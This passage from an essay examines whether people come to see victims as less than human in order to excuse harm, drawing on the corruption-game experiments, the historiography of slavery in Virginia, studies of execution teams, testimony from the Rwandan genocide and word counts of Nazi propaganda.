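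Each student earned 10 tokens by completing short tasks. The researchers then randomly paired each "allocator" with a "seller". The allocator decided how to divide the pair's 20 tokens. At the same time, without knowing the division, the seller chose how to cash them in. An honest seller got 2 pesos for every token, whoever held it. A corrupt seller accepted only 1 peso per token but kept a side payment of 10 pesos, like an official who sells a state company cheaply in return for a bribe. The instructions did not use the word "corrupt".

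If the allocator leaves the tokens at 10 each, both players get 20 pesos when the seller is honest. When the seller is corrupt, the allocator gets 10 pesos and the seller gets 20. Taking five tokens from a corrupt seller leaves both with 15 pesos, so taking tokens can be fair. Taking five from an honest seller gives the allocator 30 pesos and leaves the seller with 10. An allocator who wants more money therefore has a motive to believe the seller is corrupt.

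Some allocators could take up to eight of the seller's tokens, and others could take only two. Sellers didn't know about these limits, and allocators had seen the sellers' instructions. The limits could not affect what sellers did, so they should not have affected what allocators thought sellers did.

Allocators who could take up to eight tokens took 6 on average, while those who could take only two took 1.5. The eight-token group was also 40 percentage points more likely to say that their own partner was corrupt (p = .019). On average, they estimated that 69 percent of the sellers in the room were corrupt, compared with 49 percent in the two-token group. This last difference was less certain (p = .078), but a second experiment with a modified game and 65 allocators found a clear difference on both questions.

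### Why the researchers paid for accuracy

In most of the experiments described so far, participants could say anything about the victim without penalty. A participant who called the man in Milgram's experiment stupid might not have believed it. People who have just done something selfish may say unkind things about the victim to look better to the experimenter, or because they think the experimenter expects it. They would then be making excuses without having changed their beliefs about the victim.

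Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia offered allocators a prize for guessing the proportion of corrupt sellers to within ten percentage points. The prize was worth more than 60 percent of participants' average earnings, so an allocator who privately thought that half the sellers were corrupt would lose money by claiming that most were. Di Tella and colleagues report that allocators who could take more still gave higher estimates. This makes it more likely that they believed what they said, although a few may have given up the chance of a prize to look better.

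Researchers could offer the prize only because they could count the corrupt sellers and check people's answers. Studies of mind denial can't easily use this safeguard, because researchers can't check how much pain a stranger or a cow feels.

A known answer also shows who was wrong. Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, compared the allocators' estimates with what sellers had really done, and repeated the modified game in Zurich with 106 allocators. These were the average estimates of the percentage of corrupt sellers:

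| Experiment | Allocators who could take 2 | Allocators who could take 8 | Actual percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, first game | 49 | 69 | 75 |
| Argentina, modified game | 48 | 64 | 66 |
| Zurich, modified game | 33 | 47 | 42 |

In all three experiments, the allocators with the most to gain judged the sellers fairly accurately, and the others thought too well of them. In Zurich, Ging-Jehli and colleagues also paid 55 people with no stake in the game to guess, and their estimate of 46 percent was almost the same as that of the allocators who could take eight tokens. So the chance to take more money seems to have kept people from holding an overly kind view of their partners, and did not lead them to judge their partners too harshly. Ging-Jehli and colleagues suggest that people enjoy thinking well of someone they are sharing with, but that this costs them more when they could take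 most of that person's tokens.

The allocators' beliefs can also be explained without excuses. A seller left with only a few tokens gains more from the side payment than one who keeps ten. Allocators who could take eight tokens may have found it hard to ignore this and assumed that sellers would protect themselves against a big loss, even though sellers didn't know about the limits.

In another treatment, Di Tella and colleagues tried to rule out self-deception by forcing allocators to take a fixed number of tokens. The average estimate was 56 percent, between those of the two groups who could choose. This would fit the idea that people need an excuse mainly for what they do freely, but the treatment had only about 15 allocators, and its sellers faced a different decision.

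Ging-Jehli and colleagues also designed a game in which one player could take chips from another before the other could take some back. Players who took everything expected much more greed from their partners than players who took less. Because the takers as a group were no more cynical than neutral observers, it is more likely that people who feared a greedy partner took more to protect themselves than that people rationalized their taking afterward.

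The original effect has also been hard to replicate. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a version of the first game in Cologne with 118 participants and found the reverse. Of the allocators who could take eight tokens, 57 percent thought their partner had accepted the side payment, compared with 86 percent of those who could take two. The two groups' average answers to the question with a prize did not differ significantly. Verrina had made the side payment larger relative to the value of the tokens, let allocators know their limit from the start, and stopped telling them that the experimenter would prefer sellers to accept the low price. If such changes can reverse the result, the effect is fragile. Another replication by Ahumada and colleagues (2022) found only a marginal effect on allocators' beliefs about their own partner and none on their estimates for the whole session.

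### Two excuses for taking money

Even when the corruption game changed allocators' beliefs, it changed what they believed about sellers' honesty. Deciding that sellers are greedy makes taking the tokens look fair, but it doesn't deny them a mind, since accepting a bribe requires a plan and a choice. People who imagined pricking a stranger with a pin for $10 instead came to see the stranger as less able to think and feel, which makes the harm look small.

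The difference may come from what each experiment allowed people to believe. The sellers might have cheated, so allocators could blame them for cheating. The ordinary stranger had done nothing, and the researchers asked only about his mind. This resembles Lerner's idea that onlookers look for a misdeed first. No one in these studies could choose between blaming the victim for a misdeed and denying his mind, so the studies can't show which excuse people prefer.

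Even without hatred, the prospect of gain can probably make people think somewhat less well of those they profit from. In the corruption game, though, people lost only some unjustified goodwill, and two of the replications mostly failed to find this effect. The evidence that gain makes people see less mind in a human victim is even weaker, and depends mainly on one experiment about an imaginary pinprick. In a better test, researchers would pay people to cause a stranger real but mild pain, ask them how much it hurt him, and compare their answers with those of people who watched a computer cause the same pain.

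Such an experiment would still last only a few minutes, whereas people who live off the labour of others, as slaveholders did, have years of profit to justify and neighbours who share their excuses.

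## Slavery in the Americas and the belief in racial inferiority

For more than three centuries, colonists in the Americas and their descendants profited from the labour of enslaved Africans, and many of them believed that Black people were inferior by nature. If people look down on those they have harmed in order to excuse the harm, slavery should have come first and the belief in Black inferiority afterwards. Historians have argued about which came first since at least the 1940s, and much of the argument concerns the English colony of Virginia.

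In *Capitalism and Slavery*, the historian Eric Williams (1944) made the classic case that "[s]lavery was not born of racism: rather, racism was the consequence of slavery." He argued that planters turned to Africans because their labour was cheap, and that the "subhuman" traits people saw in them were "only the later rationalizations". Williams pointed out that unfree workers in the New World had been brown, white, black and yellow. Planters had first relied heavily on white indentured servants, who owed several years of work in return for their passage. But the supply ran short, and some recruits accepted food and clothes in advance and then sued for unlawful detention.

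### Why the belief might have come late

During Virginia's tobacco boom of the 1620s, most of the labourers were English. Masters bought and sold them, staked them in card games and sometimes killed them with impunity. In *Slavery, Race and Ideology in the United States of America* (1990), Barbara Fields doubts that shared skin colour restrained the masters. In her view, English servants avoided lifelong slavery because they had weapons, outnumbered their masters and could claim rights that English labourers had won over centuries. News of their enslavement would also have deterred future immigrants. Africans had no such rights in English law, and they were brought by force, so such news could not keep them away.

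Price mattered too. Until the 1660s, an African slave cost twice as much as an English servant with a five-year term and would probably die within five years. Then people in Virginia began to live longer and fewer servants arrived, which made slaves the better investment regardless of what planters believed about African minds.

According to Fields, slavery existed for about a hundred years before Americans developed a systematic belief in racial inferiority to explain it. At first, nearly everyone owed obedience to a superior, and a slave was only the lowest of many subordinates. After the American Revolution, most white people regarded liberty as a natural right, so they needed to explain why some people were not free. In terms of dissonance theory, slavery contradicted few of a Virginia planter's beliefs in 1650, but it clearly contradicted the belief in natural liberty professed by slaveholders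 who signed the Declaration of Independence.

Fields also points to Russia, where some noblemen sincerely believed that serfs had black bones. Masters and serfs were the same colour, so people can evidently invent a natural difference when they can't see one.

But even if slavery came first, guilt need not explain the belief. Fields thinks people come to regard whatever they see every day as natural, and more readily see others as inferior when they are already oppressed. A farmer who owned no slaves could come to believe they were inferior just by seeing them in his neighbour's fields, much as Lerner's onlookers disparaged a woman they hadn't hurt. The historians Oscar and Mary Handlin, in *Letters to the Editor*, come closer to describing an excuse. They argued that colonists gradually gave Africans a lower status because the Africans were strange to them and helpless, and that the need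 to justify this status eventually produced racism.

### Contempt before slavery

The Handlins were replying to Carl Degler, who argued in *Slavery and the Genesis of American Race Prejudice* (1959) that colonists had discriminated against Black people before any law established slavery. In a 1976 letter to The New York Review of Books, Degler agreed that slavery arose from a need for labour, but said this couldn't explain why only people of colour became slaves. His best evidence came from New England, where colonists enslaved Black people even though few lived there and their labour was not important. Prejudice seems to explain this better than profit does. Still, New Englanders could buy slaves only because other people had built a profitable trade in them.

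George Fredrickson, in a 1974 review for The New York Review of Books, put more weight on self-interest. English colonists knew that other Europeans held Africans as slaves, and the Africans whom traders offered them had no contracts and no government to protect them. The two sides read much of the same evidence differently:

| Evidence | Prejudice came first | Slavery came first |
|---|---|---|
| Colonists held only Africans and Native Americans in hereditary slavery | Degler: they already thought less of people with dark skin | Fields: these people lacked the rights and bargaining power of English servants |
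| Early laws and customs treated Black people worse than white servants | Degler: they had an especially low place before slavery was legal | The Handlins: the English treated all sorts of strangers worse, including the Irish |
| Black and white servants lived together and ran away together | Degler: a few individual cases don't show what was typical | Fredrickson: unfree workers felt solidarity across racial lines |

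Winthrop Jordan (1968), in *The Simultaneous Invention of Slavery and Racism*, read the accounts of early travellers to West Africa to find out what the English thought of Africans before owning many slaves. Many travellers called Africans "brutish" or "beastly", and the English already associated the colour black with dirt and evil. This counts against Williams, since these travellers had no slaveholding of their own to justify.

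It is less clear that they were dehumanizing anyone in the relevant sense. Jordan thinks they knew perfectly well that Africans were men. Most of them expected Africans to behave better in better circumstances, and they attributed failures of reason to savagery, not inborn stupidity. This view demeaned a whole people but mostly did not deny their capacity to feel. Jordan also suggests that the slave trade made it more tempting to compare Africans to animals. In 1651 the Guinea Company told one of its captains to buy as many Africans as his ship could carry and to fill any remaining space with cattle.

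Contempt for Africans was older than the English colonies. According to an essay on the origins of American slavery for the College Board, medieval Arabs came to associate the most degrading work with Black slaves, and the Arabic word for a slave came to mean a Black slave. Their stereotypes probably spread to Spain and Portugal. So the prejudice may have come before slavery in Virginia but still have been a product of slavery elsewhere. In that case, the English would have adopted an excuse that other people had made for their own slaveholding.

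### Virginia from 1619 to 1705

The first Africans known to have reached English Virginia arrived in 1619. Historians would most like to know how colonists treated them over the next twenty years, but hardly any evidence survives. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog describes a 1962 essay in which Jordan concluded that no one can tell whether Black and white servants were treated alike between 1620 and 1640. As late as 1645, Virginia had fewer than 500 Black inhabitants.

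In July 1640, Virginia's highest court sentenced three servants who had run away to Maryland together. The two white men, a Dutchman and a Scot, got extra years of service. The judges ordered the third, a Black man called John Punch, to serve his master for the rest of his life. Encyclopedia Virginia's *General Court Responds to Runaway Servants and Slaves (1640)* describes this as possibly the first legal distinction between Europeans and Africans in the colony's courts.

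The judges' order came two decades before any Virginia statute mentioned slaves, so the practice came before the law. It is less clear whether it also came before the belief that Black people were inferior. Degler would argue that the judges must already have thought less of Black people to punish Punch so much more severely than the white men for the same offence. But the white men may simply have been better protected, as Fredrickson's argument suggests, and the order contains nothing about what Punch could think or feel.

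Other records from the next twenty years show masters assuming that Black workers would serve for life. In one price list, the white servants have a number of years beside their names and the Black servants have only the word "Negro". In 1661 the assembly passed a law, reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia's *English running away with negroes*, about English servants who ran away with Black people "incapable of makeing satisfaction by addition of time". A court couldn't add years to service that already lasted for life, so the legislators were taking for granted a form of slavery that they had not yet defined.

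Virginia's assembly began to define slavery in law in December 1662. There were doubts about whether a child with an English father and a Black mother was free, and the assembly decided that children would have the status of their mothers. A master who fathered a child with a woman he owned would therefore own the child as well. Macmillan's *Virginia Slave Laws, 1662 and 1667* connects these laws with the growing demand for labour on tobacco farms and notes that several followed West Indian models. The assembly offered no theory of African inferiority to justify the rule, but the same act doubled the fine for Christians who had sex outside marriage with a Black person, which suggests some distaste as well as a concern for property.

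Europeans had long associated slavery with being a heathen, so masters worried that a slave who became a Christian could claim freedom. In 1667 Virginia's assembly passed *An act declaring that baptisme of slaves doth not exempt them from bondage* (text in Encyclopedia Virginia), so that masters, "ffreed from this doubt", could let their slaves convert. The legislators kept slavery and weakened a traditional justification for it. They would hardly have done so if colonists held slaves mainly because they believed that heathens deserved it.

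The law also assumed that slaves had souls to save, which some planters denied. In 1680 the clergyman Morgan Godwyn reported hearing that Africans were "but Brutes", and a West Indian told him that they had no more soul than animals. In his reply to the Handlins, Degler used these remarks as evidence of early racism. But Godwyn published them forty years after the Punch case, and he was arguing with people who didn't want their slaves baptized and stood to lose them if conversion led to freedom. The remarks are among the clearest early examples of a belief that suited slaveholders, and they fit Williams's order of events at least as well as Degler's.

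Skin colour still did not fully determine a person's status. In 1675 a Black servant called Phillip Gowen sued for his freedom and won both his freedom and three barrels of corn. The following year, landless freedmen, servants and slaves joined a rebellion that burned the colony's capital. Fields believes that this made rich planters afraid of poor white men with guns, and that slaves from Africa arrived at a convenient time to replace them. By the end of the century, Virginia had around 10,000 Black inhabitants.

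Over the same period, the laws began to use the word "white". In 1680 the assembly set a penalty for any "negroe or other slave" who raised a hand against a Christian. An editor indexing the colony's laws in 1823 described the victim as "a white man", but legislators themselves were using "white" by 1691, when they banned marriages between white people and Black or Native American people. The 1705 code, excerpted in the American Social History Project's *Colonial Virginia Laws on Slavery and Servitude (1639-1705)*, repeated the rules on baptism and mothers, forbade slaves to carry weapons and fined ministers 10,000 pounds of tobacco for marrying a mixed couple. It also let anyone kill certain runaways who failed to return.

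So practice came before law throughout, as Jordan agrees, and the language of race spread as slavery grew. Contempt is much harder to date. Jordan reasoned that the lesser forms of discrimination should appear after slavery was well established if slavery caused prejudice, and before slavery if prejudice caused it. In Virginia and Maryland they appeared at about the same time, so he concluded that slavery and prejudice "generated each other". That may be right, but there are so few records from before 1640 that the two would seem to appear together whichever came first.

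Commonplace's *Americans on the James* describes the historian Edmund Morgan's view that race prejudice in Virginia might have been difficult to tell from class prejudice before 1660. Wealthy English people had long talked about their own poor as somewhat less than human, and planters may at first have looked down on African workers for being poor and unfree, as they did on white servants.

### The griefs of the enslaved

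In 1748 the French philosopher Montesquieu wrote a short chapter of *The Spirit of the Laws* in the voice of someone defending African slavery. The speaker cannot believe that Africans are human, because if they were, "we would have to wonder whether we ourselves are Christians." As the website Theories of Race explains, Montesquieu detested slavery and meant the chapter ironically.

The joke is that the speaker argues backwards. Christians do not treat human beings like this, he reasons, and we are Christians, so these are not human beings. He resolves the kind of conflict Festinger described two centuries later, as Ruth might have done when she decided that Tomas hardly minded losing his flat. The passage is evidence that a perceptive observer in the 1740s thought slavery's defenders reasoned this way, but not that they did, since Montesquieu made the speaker up.

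Thomas Jefferson, a slaveholder, claimed in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) that enslaved people's "griefs are transient" and that they felt afflictions less and forgot them sooner. He also thought that love among Black people was more a matter of desire than of tender sentiment. The claim about grief is mind denial, and the claim about love resembles infrahumanization.

Jefferson also wrote that Black people seemed to need less sleep, because after a day of hard labour they would stay up until midnight for the slightest amusement. He didn't consider that the evening might be the only time they had to themselves. This claim and the one about grief would both be convenient for a man who worked people all day and could sell their relatives.

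Jefferson, however, wanted Virginia to free its slaves gradually and send them away, and he cited natural differences as a reason why the races couldn't live together. The introduction to *Query XIV* from Monticello, the museum at his plantation, contrasts his hatred of slavery with his racist views. According to dissonance theory, owners like him, who thought slavery was wrong but kept slaves anyway, should rationalize the most. But he had also grown up among slaveholders and could have learned these ideas as a boy, before he had much to feel guilty about.

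Jefferson contradicted himself in a way that suggests his belief in Black inferiority served a purpose. He described Black people's griefs as brief, but in the same chapter, when arguing for the removal of freed people, he predicted that they would keep "ten thousand recollections" of the injuries white people had done them. People are often inconsistent without having a motive, but here each claim suited the point he was making.

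### From necessary evil to positive good

Most southern politicians of the next generation still spoke apologetically of slavery, often calling it an evil they couldn't safely end. Senator John C. Calhoun told them to stop in a February 1837 speech known as *Slavery a Positive Good*, in which he responded to abolitionist petitions by calling slavery "instead of an evil, a good". The number of slaves in the United States had grown from about 700,000 in 1790 to more than two million by 1830. The Bill of Rights Institute's introduction to *John C. Calhoun, "Slavery as a Positive Good," 1837* links the new defence to the growing abolitionist movement, Nat Turner's slave revolt and the expansion of a lucrative business.

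Americans had been holding slaves for two centuries by then, so the harm alone can't explain the timing. But other people had begun loudly accusing slaveholders of doing wrong. Fredrickson had suggested something similar about the Declaration of Independence. People who believed that all men are created equal could answer critics who called them inconsistent or inhumane by deciding that Black people were not fully men.

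Calhoun's best-known argument, by contrast, was that in every wealthy and civilized society one part of the community had lived on the labour of another. He also called slavery indispensable to the "peace and happiness" of both races, a phrase quoted in the introduction to *The "Positive Good" of Slavery*. Someone who says that slaves are happy credits them with feelings but denies that slavery hurts them. In Bandura's terms, Calhoun was making the act sound better. He also disparaged Black people's minds by claiming that the races differed in intellect, but part of his case depended on their being able to feel happiness.

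From the 1840s, a group of American scientists promoted the theory that human races had separate origins, and defenders of slavery welcomed it. Fields cautions that southern slaveholders more often said that God had ordained inequality, and that scientific racism reached its height in the South only after slavery had ended. If the theory existed mainly to excuse slaveholding, it should have been most popular before slavery ended, though it could have served to excuse segregation instead.

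### Doctrine and private belief

Calhoun told the Senate that the honour and interests of the people he represented were at stake. A politician in his position has reason to defend slavery whatever he privately thinks, so the speech is poor evidence of what slaveholders believed. Economists reduced the risk of insincere answers in the corruption game by paying people for accurate guesses. Plantation owners had a roughly similar incentive to be accurate, because they lost money if they misjudged the enslaved people who grew their crops.

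When money was at stake, slaveholders' behavior often contradicted the doctrine of racial inferiority. Fields notes that a planter might take a slave's word over a white overseer's, because overseers came and went while the slaves stayed, and the planter wanted a crop. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist, said that the first antislavery lecture he ever heard was his master explaining why slaves must not learn to read. Such a ban would have been unnecessary if slaves couldn't reason. Laws against slaves carrying weapons likewise make sense only if legislators thought that slaves could plan a revolt.

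All of these examples concern agency, however. An owner had to be realistic about whether people could plan an escape, but being wrong about how long a mother grieved for a child he had sold had much less serious consequences for him. If slaveholders deceived themselves, they would have found it easier to do so about feelings, and that self-deception would also have relieved the most guilt. Jefferson's remark is consistent with this, but a single owner's remark isn't enough evidence to establish it.

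A belief can also outlast the need that produced it. Someone born in Virginia in 1820 would have heard from childhood that Black people were inferior, and could believe it without ever having felt guilty. Alexis de Tocqueville observed in the 1830s that prejudice remained immovable in parts of the United States where slavery was receding. Alexander's history of the idea of race prejudice describes how some Americans then used the supposed permanence of prejudice to argue against abolition, and later for segregation. By then, the original excuse had become a fact about society that people cited to justify further harm.

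Some people who faced the same facts reached a different conclusion. Abolitionists could see what Jefferson considered natural limits as effects of slavery. Lydia Maria Child, a white writer from Massachusetts, accepted that her country was guilty and argued for ending slavery. The title page of her *An Appeal in Favor of that Class of Americans Called Africans* (1833) opens with the line "We have offended, Oh! my countrymen!" Douglass said that Black people owed their enslavement to "not color, but crime", meaning the crime of those who held them.

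These differences roughly fit the theory that belief in racial inferiority served as an excuse for slavery, because Child owned no slaves and Douglass had been one. But having a stake in slavery is a poor guide to who held the belief. Fields argues that many opponents of slavery accepted that Black people were inferior, and that racial ideology mattered most in the northern states, where few white people owned slaves and needed an excuse for it.

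Historians can't randomly assign people to own slaves, the way psychologists can assign white Americans to read about past killing. The closest substitute would be to compare the letters of immigrants who arrived without slaves and later bought some with those of neighbours who bought none. If only the buyers began to describe Black people's feelings differently after the purchase, that would be better evidence of rationalization than any statute. Historians would still have to infer from the letters whether the writers felt guilty, whereas interviewers have asked some executioners and perpetrators of genocide directly.

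## Executioners and perpetrators of genocide

American prison staff who carry out executions have to justify a killing, and they have many excuses available. The state orders them to do it, a jury has approved it, and the inmate has usually murdered someone. Prisons also split the work into small tasks. In *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura describes teams in which one guard straps down the inmate's left leg, another the right leg, two more the arms and torso, and a fifth the head. A guard at San Quentin prison in California who strapped down the legs in 126 executions said, "I wasn't the executioner."

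If dissonance theory is right, people with this many excuses should have little need to think of inmates as less than human.

### Execution teams, support staff and guards

Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, compared three groups of staff at penitentiaries in three southern states: execution teams, who did the killing; support teams, who comforted the condemned inmate and his victims' families; and guards who had no part in executions. The researchers interviewed nearly 250 people, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW RESOURCE*, and assessed them on Bandura's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement.

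The questionnaire had 19 statements, some of which appear in La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*. The statements included claims that the Bible teaches that murder must be avenged, that executions today keep suffering to a minimum, and that murderers have forfeited their right to life.

Execution teams scored highest on justifying executions, denying personal responsibility and dehumanizing inmates. They were far more likely than the uninvolved guards to agree that condemned inmates had lost important human qualities. They dehumanized inmates even though they could also point to their orders and divided duties, perhaps because no single excuse was enough.

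The Death Penalty Information Center reports that staff were more morally disengaged the closer they were to the execution, but support teams were an exception. They rejected morally disengaged views more firmly than guards who had nothing to do with executions. People whose job is to comfort a condemned man may find it harder to think of him as subhuman.

The support teams also provide the study's best hint that participation changes people. Bandura reports that their members went from rejecting disengaged views to holding them as they took part in more executions, but he doesn't attribute this change to guilt. Support staff listen to families describe how brutally the inmate killed someone they loved, and hearing enough of these stories may make anyone think worse of murderers. The staff who felt most sympathy for inmates may also have left the job early, so those who had taken part in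 the most executions were the ones who had never minded much.

Staff who agreed that inmates had lost important human qualities may have been thinking of conscience or compassion. A man without a conscience can still be terrified of dying, so their agreement could reflect a low opinion of inmates' character rather than a denial that inmates can feel.

Research on the public's attitudes to criminals gives some reason to suspect this. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* reports six preregistered studies. The researchers first confirmed an earlier finding that people who attribute fewer human traits to criminals want harsher punishments for them. They then examined how desirable the traits were, and found that attributing undesirable traits, rather than fewer human traits, predicted punishment.

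### Before or after the first execution

Osofsky and his colleagues set out to test whether moral disengagement enables staff to carry out executions, which assumes that the belief comes before the killing. But their study compared different people at one point in time (a cross-sectional design). They would have got the same results if people who already saw murderers as subhuman had volunteered for the team, if new members had adopted this view to get through their first execution, or if they had adopted it afterwards to live with what they had done. Webber (2014) makes this criticism in *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*.

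The executioners' own comments don't establish whether dehumanization followed the killing as a rationalization. One said that getting to know the inmates makes the work hard, and that staff who don't know them can do their job. He was protecting himself in advance. Another said it was easier when inmates talked about killing people as casually as eating a bag of potato chips. He was reacting to the inmates' own behavior. A third said his first execution had really affected him but the next two or three had not, and added, "It affected me that it didn't affect me." He had got used to killing, and nothing in his remark suggests he thought less of the inmates than before.

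Last-minute reprieves might allow a better test. Researchers could interview new team members before their first scheduled execution and again after the date, then compare members who carried out the execution with members whose assigned execution a court halted. Both groups would have joined the team and prepared to kill, whether or not the execution took place.

### Workers who turned against the death penalty

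Other prison workers reacted to executions in the opposite way. NPR (2022) interviewed people involved in executions through their jobs and found that the experience had changed many of their views on capital punishment. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Hidden Casualties*, none of the 16 people NPR interviewed supported the death penalty afterwards. Workers described insomnia, nightmares, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Only one had received any psychological support from the government.

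Dissonance theory also allows for this outcome, since someone who has helped kill an inmate can accept that the killing was wrong and turn against the institution that ordered it. People who do so may still feel terrible.

How people respond may depend on how much choice they had. Many of the workers NPR interviewed had little choice, because executions were a required part of their job, while a few said they had volunteered and weren't much bothered. Most of the 50 death-row staff Michael Osofsky had earlier interviewed at one prison worked there by choice, according to Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers*. A volunteer has to defend his own decision instead of blaming the state, as a conscript can. However, we would see the same difference if volunteers had simply never objected to executions.

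The interviewers may also have spoken to different kinds of people, or been told different things. Workers who have nightmares have more reason to talk to a journalist than workers who don't. Staff interviewed at a prison may be reluctant to criticize what it does, and in Osofsky's earlier project the interviewer's father was the prison's senior mental health consultant. NPR's interviews still show that taking part in killing doesn't always lead people to defend it.

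### Rwanda and the killers' own accounts

The sociologist Aliza Luft has made the strongest case that dehumanization can follow mass killing. Her argument draws on the Holocaust and on Rwanda, where Hutus murdered close to a million Tutsis in a few months in 1994. According to Brennan and colleagues' summary, she argues that dehumanization may sometimes result from violence instead of causing it. Calling the victims less than human helps killers justify what they have already done and eases their guilt and trauma. It also reinforces the social norms that keep the violence going.

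Dehumanizing language also has a social function beyond private rationalization. When a man calls Tutsis snakes in front of his group, he signals that killing is normal and expected, whether or not he believes what he says. If the others respond in kind, each of them has an excuse that the rest approve of. New killers then hear this language before they have hurt anyone, so one man's excuse for a past killing can help lead another man to kill for the first time.

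Luft's work on Rwanda also describes Hutus who killed at some times and held back or saved people at others. This makes more sense if they were responding to pressure from other people and the situation, and explaining their behavior to themselves as they went along. A settled belief that Tutsis were not human would not easily explain the changes in their behavior.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument by having people kill insects. Webber describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues had people kill bugs, then told some that earlier participants had done so willingly and others that earlier participants had refused. Those told that others had killed willingly were less distressed. In his thesis, he found that people felt less guilty about killing insects he had described in dehumanizing terms than insects he had described neutrally.

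Killing bugs is very different from killing neighbours, and the results varied across the thesis's four studies. Webber also supplied the low opinion of the insects rather than testing whether people would form one themselves. Still, the experiments support two of Luft's assumptions, that a lower view of the victim can reduce guilt and that approval from others makes killing easier to bear.

The best-known testimony from Rwanda comes from imprisoned Hutu killers whom the French journalist Jean Hatzfeld interviewed for a book published in 2003. One of them recalled that when they found a Tutsi hiding in the marshes, they no longer saw a human being with thoughts and feelings like their own. Psychologists describe mind denial in almost the same terms. "No longer" also suggests that he had once seen his Tutsi neighbours differently and that the change came during the killing, as Luft's argument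 would predict.

But he said this years later, in prison, to a stranger who was going to publish it. There are at least three ways to explain his account:

1. Propaganda had convinced him before he killed anyone, and he has the timing wrong.
2. The belief came to him as he killed, because it made killing easier to live with.
3. He always knew that the Tutsis in the marshes were people like him, and he adopted the belief later, or merely claims to have held it.

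The last two are both rationalization, but they happen at different times, and someone who merely claims to have held a belief has made an excuse without changing his mind. The excuse also appeals to a prisoner, because saying he didn't see the victims as people suggests he wasn't fully in control of himself. It also lets him avoid admitting that he killed neighbours whose fear he understood, perhaps to get their property. So the testimony is better evidence that killers find dehumanization a useful explanation afterwards than that they experienced it at the time.

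Statements that don't benefit the speaker deserve more trust. The American executioner whose own lack of feeling disturbed him had little to gain by mentioning it. Documents written during a genocide don't rely on later memory, though their writers may have had other reasons to lie.

### Mental-state words in Nazi propaganda

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, studied how Nazi propagandists described the minds of Jews before and during the Holocaust. They took 140 pieces of propaganda from an archive of English translations and extracted the passages about Jews, which came to 57,011 words published between November 1927 and April 1945. A computer program counted words from a list of 326 that refer to mental states. Words such as "plan" and "think" count as agency, and words such as "hurt" and "enjoy" count as experience.

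The researchers dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces moved from more limited shootings to the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians. For each kind of word, they fitted one straight line to its use in the months before that date and another to its use in the months after. The two lines show whether the words were already becoming more or less common, whether their use jumped when the mass murder began, and whether the trend changed afterwards. They repeated the analysis on 36,391 words from the same propaganda that did not refer to Jews.

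These were the results, as percentages of all words:

| Measure | Passages about Jews | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Experience: monthly trend before July 1941 | −0.004 | +0.01 |
| Agency: monthly trend before July 1941 | −0.002 (not significant) | +0.01 |
| Experience: jump in July 1941 | +0.32 (not significant) | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Agency: jump in July 1941 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Experience: change in monthly trend afterwards | +0.009 (not significant) | −0.02 |
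| Agency: change in monthly trend afterwards | +0.01 (p = .064) | −0.02 |

Before the mass murder began, propagandists used fewer and fewer experience words about Jews. The drop was small, about six or seven words per thousand over nearly fourteen years. Words for negative emotions showed no trend over the same period, so the propaganda had not simply become more hostile. Experience words became more common in passages about other subjects.

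This sequence fits the view that dehumanization prepares the way for violence. If propagandists had excused the murders by denying that Jews could feel, experience words should have become even rarer after July 1941. They did not, and the estimated change is a slight increase.

However, the Nazis had been harming Jews long before July 1941. By then they had taken away German Jews' citizenship, burned synagogues and forced Polish Jews into ghettos. Part of the decline in experience words could therefore reflect attempts to excuse persecution already under way. A single straight trend line starting in 1927 can't show whether the drop began before or after the Nazis took power in 1933.

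After July 1941, propagandists attributed more agency to Jews. Words such as "plans", "goal", "evil", "infernal", "guilty", "hatred" and "sadistic" became more common, while "love" and "benevolent" became rarer. Landry and colleagues call this demonization. The propagandists portrayed Jews as able to scheme but subhuman in moral character.

The researchers suggest two explanations. Shooting Jewish civilians sickened and traumatized many of the men who did it, and propagandists may have made the victims seem guilty to give these men a comforting rationalization. Alternatively, the Nazis may have felt threatened because the invasion of the Soviet Union was going badly and they imagined that Jews were directing the Soviet war effort. People pay more attention to an enemy's intentions when they feel threatened, and words related to threat were more common after July 1941.

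The control passages weaken both explanations. Agency words jumped by almost the same amount in passages that had nothing to do with Jews, so the jump may reflect a general change in wartime writing. The two sets of passages differed only in their later trends, and the rising trend in agency words about Jews narrowly missed statistical significance. The kinds of words that increased are more informative than their number, because a general wartime style would not obviously lead writers to call Jews guilty and sadistic.

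The method is also crude because it counts "hatred" and "sadistic" as experience words, so a writer who calls Jews sadistic is scored as attributing feelings to them. Only 58 of the 210 months had at least 100 words of usable text, and far more months were missing before July 1941 than after. One person chose all the passages, and the archive isn't a representative sample of Nazi propaganda. Landry and colleagues also ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they describe their results as suggestive.

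Even a perfect count would measure only what propagandists wanted readers to think. *The (moral) language of hate*, another quantitative study of Nazi propaganda, describes such writing as deliberately designed to shape how people see things. The writers didn't have to believe it, and most of them had not shot anyone. Letters that policemen and soldiers wrote home before and after their first massacre would be better evidence of whether killing changed how they saw their victims.

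### Hated for human qualities

The psychologist Harriet Over, who worked on the emotion experiments with Enock, doubts that victims of genocide are seen as less than human at all. In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2021), she argues that perpetrators attribute to their victims antisocial traits typical of humans, such as jealousy, spite and cunning. In her view, being seen as having these traits can put people at greater risk, whereas being compared to an animal may not, since people take great care of some animals.

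Over points out that propagandists mix nonhuman and human descriptions of their targets. In a 1939 text, the Nazi Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and beggars. A text the Nazi propaganda office distributed in 1944 described them as an infection and also as slanderers who wanted to dominate the world. A rat can't be a thief or a traitor. Calling someone a rat works as an insult only because the target is human, and the philosopher Kate Manne has noted that nobody keeps telling a rat that it is a rat.

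Over adds that people also compare themselves to animals. Propagandists in Rwanda compared Tutsis to snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag.

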